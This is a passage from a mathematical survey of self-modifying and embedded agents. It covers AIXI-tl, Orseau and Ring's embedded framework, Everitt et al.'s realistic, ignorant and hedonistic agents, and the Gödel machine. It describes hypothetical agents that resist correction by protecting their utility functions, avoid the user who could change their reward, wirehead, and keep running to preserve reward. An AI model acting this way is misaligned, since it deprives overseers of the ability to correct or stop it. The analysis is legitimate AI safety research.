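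AIXI-tl and every rival that Theorem 14 covers are deterministic programs, so none of them gets any reward in this world. The theorem therefore ranks AIXI-tl correctly, but only among programs that all fail. An agent that chooses its actions by coin toss does better than any of them.

#### Treating memory as evidence

An agent that suspects its memory can't even be sure what time it is. Orseau and Ring propose that it should treat its present memory $m$ as a piece of evidence and ask which worlds would produce it. For an agent that only predicts and doesn't act, they define the probability of $m$ as

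$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \cdot \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t = m} \gamma_t$$

The outer sum covers every environment program $q$, with its prior weight $w_q$. The inner sum covers every time $t$ at which $q$ would leave the agent with memory $m$. The factor $\gamma_t$ gives earlier times more weight, which keeps the sum finite if the same memory recurs forever, and $\Gamma$ is the total of these factors. If two programs have equal prior weight, and the factors for the times at which they produce $m$ add up to 0.3 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the first is 1.5 times as likely.

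This lets the agent reason without assuming its memory is intact, but it provides no performance guarantee. The optimal policy becomes stochastic, chosen from all policies that a program can approximate. Orseau and Ring define this policy but don't show how to find it.

### Whether AIXI can represent its own death

Besides giving an agent false memories, the world can stop it from running. Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) argues that AIXI and AIXI-tl can't represent a world that continues without them. Its example is a robot that drops an anvil on the computer it runs on. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output its percepts, and its action rule is based on the assumption that it will keep choosing actions. AIXI may predict that its camera will break, but on Bensinger's account it will always predict that some percept will follow.

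The defender proposes to train the robot by punishing it as it approaches danger. Bensinger replies that the robot would learn to avoid what its programmers think is dangerous, and would miss any dangers they didn't foresee. The robot might also notice that nobody punishes it when the programmers are away. Small punishments near a cliff also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, so a good Bayesian might think it worth checking for one.

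The defender next proposes including programs that halt, with halting taken as death. Bensinger replies that a program that reproduces the agent's history and then stops needs an instruction for stopping, so some shorter program that reproduces the same history and continues gets more weight for its simplicity. The defender points out that a simple rule can predict endless zeros after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, but Bensinger doubts that the complicated record of a robot's life would ever resemble a countdown. He conceded in the comments that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI lacked a concept of death at first but eventually arrived at one.

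In fact AIXI has something close to one from the start, because its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, develop the reading of this shortfall as a chance of death. For an environment $\nu$, they define the probability that the agent dies in cycle $t$ as

$$L_\nu = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t)$$

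where the sum covers all possible percepts $e_t$. If no percept arrives, the agent has no input and can't act again. They prove that every policy has the same value in this environment as in one where the missing probability leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0. Missing probability contributes nothing to expected reward, and neither does a reward of 0. The agent can therefore avoid death without any explicit symbol for it.

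#### Why the reward scale matters

Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but it can change them if one choice ends the rewards. Suppose an agent has four cycles left and earns 0.5 in each if it stays alive. Staying alive is worth 2 and dying at once is worth 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −2 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to die.

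Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment and receives nonnegative rewards avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some action has positive value. If its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using this result as a safety device, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself much further. They also acknowledge that a suicidal agent could itself be dangerous.

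AIXI-tl is self-preserving because Hutter assumes nonnegative rewards. Adding a constant can make negative rewards nonnegative, but where death is possible, it can also turn an agent that seeks death into one that avoids it.

#### Growing confidence in survival

AIXI's estimate of its chance of death can be badly wrong. Let μ be a world that kills the agent with probability 0.1 in every cycle. Its normalised version gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills. Each cycle that the agent survives is evidence for the safe version, since survival had a probability of 0.9 in one world and 1 in the other. With equal weights at the start, and ignoring all other environments, the agent's beliefs develop like this:

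| Cycles survived | Weight on the risky world | Estimated chance of death in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The true chance of death is 10 percent throughout. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky world, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that the weight of μ relative to its safe version never increases, and that if μ is computable, AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it follows tends to zero.

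AIXI's estimate of the chance that an action will kill it need not fall if it avoids that action. Suppose one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI takes the safe action, which would give it the same percepts whether or not the jump is fatal. It can therefore believe forever that the jump would kill it, and it loses that belief only if it takes real risks and survives them.

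These results refute Bensinger's claim that AIXI can't assign a probability to the end of its percepts. Cole Wyeth, who later wrote with Hutter about AIXI's embeddedness, made the same correction in a comment on Bensinger's post, noting that some programs in the mixture loop forever without producing more output. But Bensinger was right to worry about the weights. The probability AIXI initially assigns to death depends on the choice of universal machine, which is unrelated to real dangers such as anvils, and experience of real danger makes the estimate less accurate.

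An agent may learn more from damage it survives. One commenter imagined an AIXI running on several machines in different places and sharing data between them. Whenever someone destroys a machine, the agent loses its observations and influence at that location, which gives it evidence of what the machines do for it. Another commenter replied that the agent would still have to work out why this matters to its goals. Wyeth reported that Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice, because an agent can watch its own body through its camera and model its hardware. Wyeth allowed a possible exception for the part that produces and stores the actions. In AIXI-tl, that part includes the program whose survival the optimality theorem assumes.

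Missing probability also covers only one way for the persistence premise to fail, in which the agent stops receiving percepts. A robot whose program someone has replaced still receives percepts and acts on them, and its rewards may be high or low. To represent this case, AIXI needs environments that run the replacement program, like the one constructed for the agent that outputs its own successor.

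### Space-time embedded intelligence

Orseau and Ring's most general proposal, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), makes the agent part of its environment. It builds on two existing standards. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores a policy by its expected reward over all environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, and AIXI has the highest score. Under Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, the best program is the one that performs best on a particular computer, given its speed and memory. Orseau and Ring combine the two standards, then move the program and its memory into the environment, which can rewrite both.

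At this stage, an external device still runs the program without delay. No reward-seeking agent can now match every other agent's long-run performance in every environment, because for any program there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other program a reward of 1. The same-environment premise would rule this environment out.

The last step is to let the environment do the computing. The best program is then

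$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

- $\pi_1$ is the initial program, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of all programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. The limit corresponds to how much code the programmers are prepared to write.
- $\pi_t$ is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at time $t$. It may be a modified program of any length, or debris. $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of contents before time $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes the contents at $t$.
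- $\rho$ gives the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into $\pi_t$. It includes the physics of the computer as well as everything else that might interfere.
- $u$ assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to the contents so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of time $t$. The weights add up to 1.

The formula contains only one maximum, at the front, because the programmers choose the program once and the world computes the rest. AIXI's rule has a maximum for every future action because the agent will choose again in every cycle. The definition doesn't require the program to contain a planning procedure or any representation of $u$.

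Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The initial program is a pattern in a small square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as one part of it, called the heart, keeps its shape. Patterns that move in from outside may destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to shield it or avoid them.

Suppose the designers are comparing two patterns and don't know what is in the surrounding cells. Pattern A survives each step with probability 0.9. Pattern B builds a shield in the first step, which it survives with probability 0.8, and is safe afterwards. If only the first three steps after the start count, and they count equally, A is worth (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/3 = 0.813 and B is worth 0.8. If a fourth step also counts, A falls to 0.774, B stays at 0.8, and B becomes the better program. This comparison is correct even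 if neither pattern estimates its own chances of survival.

None of the four premises behind AIXI-tl's theorem holds here. The world determines the program at each time $t$, so the program need not persist. The agent's memory is stored with the program and can change too. Computation happens in the world and uses time and energy, so under this definition the trivial cooperator can score higher than AIXI-tl in the HeatingUp game. Because $\rho$ depends on the code itself, two programs that would take the same actions can have different values.

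Orseau and Ring add that neither AIXI nor AIXI-tl can predict changes to its own source code and memory, even in principle. This claim is too strong for complete replacements, because computable worlds in AIXI's mixture can represent them. It is more convincing for patches that leave part of an uncomputable program in place.

#### What the definition leaves open

The drawback of this generality is that the definition gives no method for building the agent, whereas Hutter gave nine steps for building AIXI-tl. $\pi^*$ is a string of bits. With a limit of 30 bits there are about 2.1 billion candidates, and finding $\pi^*$ means evaluating each one over the whole future of a world model. Orseau and Ring say that they "greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ represents the universe we live in. They also concede that for narrow tasks their framework may be a step back from Russell's, because it hides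 the loop of actions and observations that makes an agent's behavior easy to reason about.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. AIXI's definition at least implies that the agent predicts, plans, and explores when exploring looks worthwhile. The definition of $\pi^*$ alone does not show whether the best program does any of these things.

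The choice of $\rho$ strengthens this objection. Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky mixture can make AIXI follow almost any policy. The problem is worse for an embedded program. For any program of at most $\tilde l$ bits, however foolish, $\rho$ can put nearly all its weight on a world that inspects the initial code and produces high-utility contents only if it finds exactly that program. That program is then $\pi^*$. Restricting $\rho$ to realistic worlds would exclude this, but the restriction would come from physics or engineering, not from the theory.

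The definition is still useful as a standard of comparison. $V(\pi_1)$ is the expected utility of installing a given program. A designer needs to know this value in the Precommitment game, and Theorem 14 does not provide it.

Orseau and Ring avoid problems of self-reference by evaluating every program from outside. The winning program reasons about itself only as much as is best for its world, if at all. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined a variant in which the agent uses formal logic to reason about itself and treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced their work, naive versions of this agent can reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever, because each version relies on a later one to do it. A more cautious agent has the opposite problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, and can't justify even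 an obviously safe rewrite.

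## Agents that may choose their own next policy

Orseau and Ring let the world determine which program runs next. In 2016, Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter studied a simpler case, in which the agent chooses the next program itself and always gets the one it chose. They proved that a perfect optimizer does not harm itself by making this choice if it foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present utility function. AIXI-tl's method of valuing programs does not account for the effects of a rewrite, and AIXI-tl is not a perfect optimizer either.

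### An action with two parts

In each cycle $t$, the agent outputs a pair:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check a_t$, is an ordinary move in the world, and the second, $\pi_{t+1}$, is the policy for the next cycle. After the environment returns a percept, $\pi_{t+1}$ outputs the next pair, which includes $\pi_{t+2}$. An agent that always outputs its current policy as the next one never modifies itself.

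Strictly speaking, the agent outputs a name for its next policy, such as the text of a program. Some policies can't have names, because a policy assigns an action and the name of a next policy to each history, and there are always more ways to do this than there are names. This restriction is harmless, since one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

Learning does not count as self-modification here. A policy covers every possible history, so an agent that changes its behavior as it learns may still be following one policy. The definition does cover accidents, such as a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. In the model, the agent can make any change in any cycle and knows what each change will do. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but a proof that the agent won't harm itself also applies to agents with fewer options.

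In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and its successor follows the best policy for that function. For example, a chess program that submits its moves as text might discover an interface bug that lets a certain command replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Everitt and his co-authors measure performance by the original utility function, however the agent later changes. Utility in each cycle lies between 0 and 1, and each cycle counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The total is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

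### Three ways to value an action

An agent that plans in this model needs a utility function to judge future results and an assumption about which policy will choose its future actions. The paper compares three combinations:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\,\big] \\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\,\big] \\
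Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

$Q$ is the value of the action, $h'$ is the history with the new cycle added, and $V$ is the value of everything after that. The superscript on $V$ is the policy that the agent expects will determine its later actions. A hedonistic agent judges each result by the utility function it will have by then, while ignorant and realistic agents judge every result by their present one. Only the realistic agent takes into account that the policy it installs will determine its later actions.

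Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the original utility function assigns 0.8 to each cycle of work and 0 to each cycle of idling. The agent works in the current cycle and either keeps its utility function or installs the one that always returns 1. Under the new function, all actions are equally good, so suppose the agent idles from then on.

| | Keep the utility function | Install "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
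| Hedonistic value | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant value | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic value | 8 | 0.8 |
| Actual performance | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, since no plan can be worth more than 10 to it. Everitt and his co-authors prove that installing "always 1" is optimal for such an agent after every history, and that this remains true if the agent correctly predicts what its successor will do. In the worst case, the successor tries only to keep running so that it can keep receiving its perfect score, and it may be hard to stop. Alternatively, it might be indifferent to being switched off. The paper doesn't work out which outcome to expect.

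The ignorant agent neither seeks nor avoids self-modification. It assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves, so two plans with the same moves have the same ignorant value, whatever successors they install. An arbitrary tie-break can therefore leave it with a successor that idles.

The realistic agent keeps its utility function. Its values match its actual performance by definition, so its good performance is nearly tautological, as the paper acknowledges.

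### AIXI-tl claims ignorant values

Hutter defines the value of an AIXI-tl candidate as if the candidate would stay in control whatever it does, which is also the ignorant agent's assumption. Everitt and his co-authors remark that agents built on a dualist view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense.

Suppose AIXI-tl outputs a pair like the one above, and every environment in the mixture responds only to moves. Two candidates propose the same moves in every cycle, but the first proposes to keep AIXI-tl running and the second proposes to replace it with an idle program. Both have the same value, say 8. If the first can prove that it will earn at least 7.8 and the second can prove at least 7.9, both claims are valid, so AIXI-tl selects the second and installs the idle program. Requiring proofs doesn't prevent this, because the proofs assume that the winning candidate goes on acting.

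This example leaves out environments in the mixture that run the installed program and are unaffected by AIXI-tl's later outputs. In those environments, even the ignorant calculation gives the realistic answer. When they are included, whether AIXI-tl avoids a fatal change depends on how much weight they have before the change, as in the four-cycle example.

### Why the realistic agent's successors stay optimal

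The main theorem is that if the initial policy maximizes realistic value, then every later policy the agent adopts also acts optimally according to the original utility function.

The proof moves forward one cycle at a time. Suppose that $\pi_1$ chooses the action with the highest realistic value, that this action installs $\pi_2$, and that $\pi_2$ would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept. The agent could have made the same move and kept $\pi_1$. Every percept would have been just as likely, and the agent would have done better after that one and at least as well after all the others. If that percept has a probability of 1 percent, $\pi_2$'s mistake loses 2 units of utility, and the discount factor is 0.9, then installing $\pi_2$ lowers the value of the action by 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018. This contradicts the assumption that $\pi_1$ chose the best action, so $\pi_2$ must act optimally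 after every percept that can follow. Installing $\pi_3$ is part of $\pi_2$'s action, so the same argument applies to $\pi_3$ and every later policy.

The argument only covers situations that can actually arise. A successor may contain terrible instructions for histories that the agent will never reach.

Hibbard had already published a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its value, and he proves that it never modifies itself. The 2016 theorem drops this rule and lets the agent break ties in any way. A realistic agent may still modify itself, but only into one that acts equally well. According to Everitt et al., Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, even though they can harm themselves if they break ties in favor of self-modification.

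#### What the guarantee costs

A realistic agent protects its original utility function even if the designers made a mistake in it, so it resists correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyzes a similar agent, which optimizes its current reward function and takes into account that this function may change. In an example about collecting rocks and diamonds, the agent avoids both the user and the parameters of its reward function so that it can keep gathering rocks. The paper also considers agents that ignore such changes when they plan. These agents are easier to correct because they see no value in keeping their reward function, and so have no reason to stop anyone from changing it.

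A realistic agent may remove two other useful features. If designers want the agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value, the agent will prefer a successor that no longer learns. It may also install a successor without exploration routines, because these usually lower expected utility by the agent's own estimate. The theorem also doesn't protect the percepts on which utility depends, so the chess program might alter the program that reports its wins, even though it will leave its utility function alone.

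### Small errors in optimization

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but dropped the assumption of perfect optimization. Their ε-optimizer chooses an action whose realistic value is at most ε below the best available. They asked how much the agent can expect to lose from cycle $t$ onward, after it has had $t-1$ opportunities to change itself. In the worst case, the expected loss is

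$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

up to a factor of $\gamma$. The second term is simply everything there is to lose. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limits are:

| Cycle | Largest expected loss from then on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of $\delta$ from cycle $t$ onward reduces the value at cycle 1 by only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so with an initial tolerance of ε, $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. By cycle 67, $\gamma^{t-1}$ is about 0.00096. Losing all 10 remaining units then lowers the value at cycle 1 by less than 0.01, and an ε-optimizer may accept that loss.

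An agent can start with a nearly optimal policy and still later stop receiving reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent starts with $\pi_1$, which installs $\pi_2$, which installs $\pi_3$, and so on. The first 66 policies take the rewarded action, and all later ones take the other. The first policy is within 0.01 of the optimum, yet the agent receives no reward from cycle 67 onward.

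Stronger discounting speeds up the decline. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the bound reaches its maximum, now 100, only at cycle 918.

A fixed program that counts to 66 and then changes its behavior could make the same moves. It never modifies itself, yet it is just as close to the optimum at the start and does just as badly later. The decline can therefore occur without self-modification if the guarantee applies only at the start. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with a fixed agent that stays within ε of the optimum after every history, which excludes the counting program. Self-modification matters because even if $\pi_1$ would act well after every history, the agent stops using it once it installs $\pi_2$, which may not be as good.

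The reason for discounting also matters. If the agent's designers care less about later cycles, they lose at most 0.01 of what they wanted. If they added the discount factor only to make planning easier, the agent can give up everything they care about in the long run.

#### A rare percept can bring the loss forward

The bound is an average over possible histories, and a single agent can do much worse. Suppose the percept in cycle 1 is α with probability $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 in 1,000 here, and β otherwise. The agent's next action fixes its utility forever, at 1 per cycle if it takes action $a$ and at 0 if it takes $b$. An ε-optimizer may install a successor that takes $b$ after α. Seen from cycle 1, this costs 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 on average, which is within the tolerance, but an agent that happens to observe α loses all 10 units as early as cycle 2. (The paper attaches the bad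 action to the common percept β, apparently by mistake, since the average loss would then be about 9.)

Tětek and colleagues recover the theorem about perfect optimizers by setting ε to 0, but only "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. They say the original claim, which covers every sequence of percepts, has easy counterexamples. Such counterexamples need a percept that the agent considers impossible, but both papers define beliefs so that every percept has a positive probability. The original claim therefore seems correct as stated.

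#### Errors that stay the same size

An agent that optimizes perfectly but has the wrong utility function does not deteriorate in this way. If the function is never wrong by more than ε per cycle, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 in the running example. The loss can reach 0.2 when two actions are worth 1 and 0.98 but the agent rates both at 0.99, because it may then choose the worse action every time and lose 0.02 per cycle.

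If the agent's probabilities for the next percept are wrong by at most ε, the limit is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

which is about 1.65. A wrong world model can cost more than a wrong utility function because errors in prediction accumulate over the future. With an error of 1 percent per cycle, the chance that the real course of events departs from the predicted one can reach 9.6 percent after ten cycles.

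Neither limit depends on $t$. These agents optimize perfectly, but by a mistaken standard. The 2016 theorem implies that each successor acts optimally by the same standard, so the mistake passes from one policy to the next without growing.

Even a fixed limit on lost utility can be high. If the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9, it may prefer full utility for the first few cycles and none afterwards to the reverse. By the paper's formula, it can lose about 87 of a possible 100 units of utility, whether or not it can modify itself.

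### No error bound for AIXI-tl

AIXI-tl is a bounded optimizer, but nobody has proved a value of ε for it. Hutter notes that the accuracy of its candidates' claims is not uniform over cycles, so no single time limit is known to give the same accuracy in every cycle. AIXI-tl can lose further reward by switching between candidates.

Leike and Hutter proved that with a specially chosen universal machine and a small enough ε, finding actions within ε of AIXI's optimum is at least as hard as the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve that problem, so no computable agent, including AIXI-tl, can stay within this ε after every history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows how the difficulty arises for a related version of AIXI. In its construction, after the agent has observed $n$ ones followed by a zero, the better action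 depends on the answer to case $n$ of an unsolvable problem.

The bound on self-modifying agents assumes less than this, only that the agent is within ε of optimal at the start. Some computable policy always meets that condition, because discounting leaves only a limited number of cycles that matter much, and a finite table can list a good action for every history over those cycles. But the table may be far longer than $l$ bits, and there is no proof that AIXI-tl does as well as such a table.

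The two theories also weigh future rewards differently. Tětek and colleagues discount them, while Hutter adds them up without discounting until a horizon. If the horizon is a fixed final cycle, a loss in cycle 67 counts as much at the start as a loss in cycle 1, and the same proof then limits the expected loss to ε throughout. Tětek and colleagues suggest this undiscounted, finite case for future work. If the horizon moves, the danger is greater than with discounting. An agent that always looks ten cycles ahead gives no weight to what a successor does after that, so a change that ruins the successor in the eleventh cycle does not lower the agent's present estimate of future reward.

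Ignorance could hurt AIXI-tl before any of this becomes relevant. An ε-optimizer is defined by realistic values, and in the example about working and idling, an ignorant agent can lose 7.2 of its 8 units with its first change. An ε of 7.2 guarantees almost nothing. For a bound like 0.01 to apply, the candidates' claimed values would first have to be realistic, which would require proofs of what an installed program will earn. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof of this kind before every rewrite.

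*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) limits what an agent can become rather than how large its errors are. It studies guarantees that an agent learning from data will probably be approximately right, however the data are distributed. These guarantees survive self-modification if and only if the predictors the agent can reach have bounded capacity, which roughly means a limit on how many different patterns they can fit. The paper proposes allowing a change only if it improves results on separate test data by some margin and keeps the capacity below a cap.

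AIXI-tl's candidates satisfy such a cap because only finitely many programs have at most $l$ bits. A rewired AIXI-tl can install programs longer than $l$ bits, so the installed programs need not satisfy it. Capping them would restore the limit, but the resulting guarantee would cover prediction accuracy, and an agent that predicts accurately can still choose a bad successor.

### What both models keep from the dualist agent

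Everitt and his co-authors drop the persistence premise but assume that beliefs and utility functions are modification-independent. The probability of a percept then depends on the agent's moves and earlier percepts, not on the policies it has installed. They consider this reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. Tětek and colleagues make the same assumption and state explicitly that self-modification has no direct effect on the environment.

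The proof about optimal successors relies on this assumption when it replaces $\pi_2$ with $\pi_1$ and treats the percepts as unchanged. The assumption also means that the best self-modifying agent does exactly as well as the best fixed agent. An appendix to the 2016 paper shows that every self-modifying policy has the same realistic value as some policy that takes the same actions and never changes.

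In the Precommitment game, Omega trades only with a robot that has the right code in its registers. A realistic agent with modification-independent beliefs would see no advantage in installing that code, and would do so only if it happened to break a tie that way. An agent that knew how Omega decides would have a good reason to install the code, but the theorem wouldn't apply to that agent. The HeatingUp game raises the same problem, because replacing a slow program with a fast one that makes the same moves has no value in either model.

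The same-environment and free-computation premises therefore still hold. The intact-memory premise also holds, because each new policy receives the true history. Only the agent can change its policy, and the 2016 paper refers readers to Orseau and Ring for cases where the environment can change it.

Tětek and colleagues describe their setting as dualistic, with special actions for self-modification, and chose it because embedded agency still lacks adequate theoretical foundations. They note that without a clear boundary between agent and environment, it may not even be possible to define which events count as self-modification. In their model, every action has a label that identifies the next policy. A real rover's command to drive forward has no label to show that a rock will destroy its computer. Everitt and his co-authors name learning about such consequences as an important next step,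 and their theorem does not cover an agent that still has to learn them.

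## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

Everitt and his co-authors assumed an agent that already knows what every rewrite will do. The Gödel machine instead has to prove that a rewrite is beneficial before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it as a program that can replace any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. AIXI-tl also searches for proofs, but they concern fixed programs that it will run, and no proof can change how it works. The Gödel machine's guarantee covers changes to its own code, so it does not need the persistence premise. However, the guarantee is narrower than Hutter's, and a theorem of logic may prevent the machine from making many of the rewrites it was built for.

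### The parts of the machine

The machine's whole memory is one bit string, $s$, and the hardware performs one elementary operation on it per time step. Parts of $s$ hold a clock, the latest input, the current output and the program $p$. The clock keeps running while the machine computes, whereas Hutter's environment waits for the next action.

At the start, $p$ contains two routines that share the computer's time. The initial problem solver interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites, using axioms that the designers write into $p$:

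| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the memory | The instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless there is a jump |
| Reward | Rewards, and the costs of computing and acting | The total rises by 3 whenever a certain input is 11 |
| Environment | What the designers know about the world's responses | The world follows some computable probability distribution |
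| Uncertainty | Standard mathematics, including probability theory | The rules for expected values |
| Initial state | The memory at the start, including $p$ | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | What to maximize | The expected sum of rewards for the rest of the machine's life |

The program $p$ therefore contains a description of itself. This is not circular, since a program can be written to print its own text.

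AIXI-tl checks every possible proof up to a certain length. The Gödel machine instead runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something it has read from the machine's memory, so it can't insert an invalid step. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every technique whose weight $w$ is at least $2^{-i}$ for $2^i w$ steps.

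Suppose a technique with a weight of 1/1,024 needs 1,000 steps to write a useful proof. It gets 1,024 steps in phase 20 and finishes. The 20 phases together take at most about 2.1 million steps, not counting cleanup after each technique. If the proof is 100 bits long, searching all strings of that length would mean checking about $10^{30}$ of them.

### The target theorem

A proof technique also writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would carry out the rewrite. The machine may run it only after proving a target theorem, which has the form

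$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the utility function, and $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment at time $t_1$. The switchbit is a single bit of memory, and $\oplus$ means that this bit has the value shown while the rest of the memory stays the same. The machine runs switchprog if the bit is 1, and otherwise leaves $p$ alone and keeps searching. $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If the check finishes early enough, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite all of $p$.

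Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes a formal utility function and consistent axioms. Under these assumptions, if the machine switches after proving a target theorem, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different rewrite. This is because the right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of leaving $p$ unchanged. An unchanged $p$ keeps searching, so its utility already includes that of any better rewrite the search would find later.

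For example, suppose the machine has 100 units of time left and earns 0.5 per unit with its present code. It is considering rewrite A, which would earn 0.7 per unit. If it keeps searching, it will find rewrite B after 20 units and earn 0.9 per unit from then on.

| Option | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave $p$ alone and find B | 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.9 | 82 |
| Switch to A, which stops searching | 100 × 0.7 | 70 |
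| Switch to A, which keeps searching and finds B at the same time | 20 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.9 | 86 |

The version of A that stops searching is better than the present code but worse than waiting, so its target theorem is false, but the version that keeps searching qualifies. If the search took 80 units to find B, leaving $p$ alone would be worth 58, and both versions of A would qualify.

The utility of switching also includes the effects of every later rewrite that the new program would make. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the question of what prevents later changes from being destructive. The machine also can't install a utility function that predicts rewards the machine won't receive, because it evaluates the new function with its current one. In Everitt et al.'s terms, its values are realistic.

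"Globally optimal" is a strong name for this result, because the comparison covers only the rewrites that this searcher would find in its remaining life. A much better program doesn't count if the searcher never reaches it. Schmidhuber's theorem also doesn't rank the Gödel machine above any rival, whereas Theorem 14 ranks AIXI-tl above a whole class of programs.

### AIXI-tl as the initial solver

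| | AIXI-tl | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the proofs | A fixed program never claims too much | Replacing the machine's code now is better than waiting |
| Time of the search | Before the first action | Alongside the problem solver |
| Effect of a proof | A program joins the vote | Any part of the machine may change |
| Cost of computing | Left out of the value | Included in the utility |

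Schmidhuber's main criticism of AIXI-tl is that its proof searcher is fixed. AIXI-tl can never remove its constant slowdowns, which he says typically far exceed a factor of $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine can remove such a slowdown from its own code if it can prove that doing so would increase its utility. He also considers his machine more flexible, because designers can choose another utility function, such as worst-case reward.

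Schmidhuber suggests AIXI-tl as a possible initial problem solver, which the machine would replace as soon as it found a provably better strategy. His example is a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. AIXI-tl earns nothing during its set-up phase, which can last more than 100,000 years. If the machine will last 100 years and its axioms describe the lever, a short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing. Theorem 14 may rank AIXI-tl above the simple program that presses the lever, but only the simple program earns any reward within the machine's lifetime.

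Schmidhuber notes that in some worlds a machine earns the most by becoming dumb, and a Gödel machine may then delete its proof searcher. The HeatingUp game is such a world. A Gödel machine with axioms describing Omega's rule could prove that a routine that stays cool earns 2 per round instead of 1. It would earn 1 per round while the search kept it hot, then switch to the cooler routine.

In the Gödel machine's set-up, the environment responds to the machine's outputs, so to model the Precommitment game the designers would have to add axioms stating that Omega reads the machine's registers. The target theorem can take this into account because it compares states of the whole machine, including its code, and not just sequences of actions.

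A Gödel machine's designers can replace the four premises behind AIXI-tl's theorem with axioms about the actual machine. If its memory sometimes fails, for example, the axioms can include the probability of failure. Schmidhuber thinks this may be the most realistic approach, since all physical hardware makes errors. The machine could then prove only that a statement is true with a certain probability.

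### What the axioms can't guarantee

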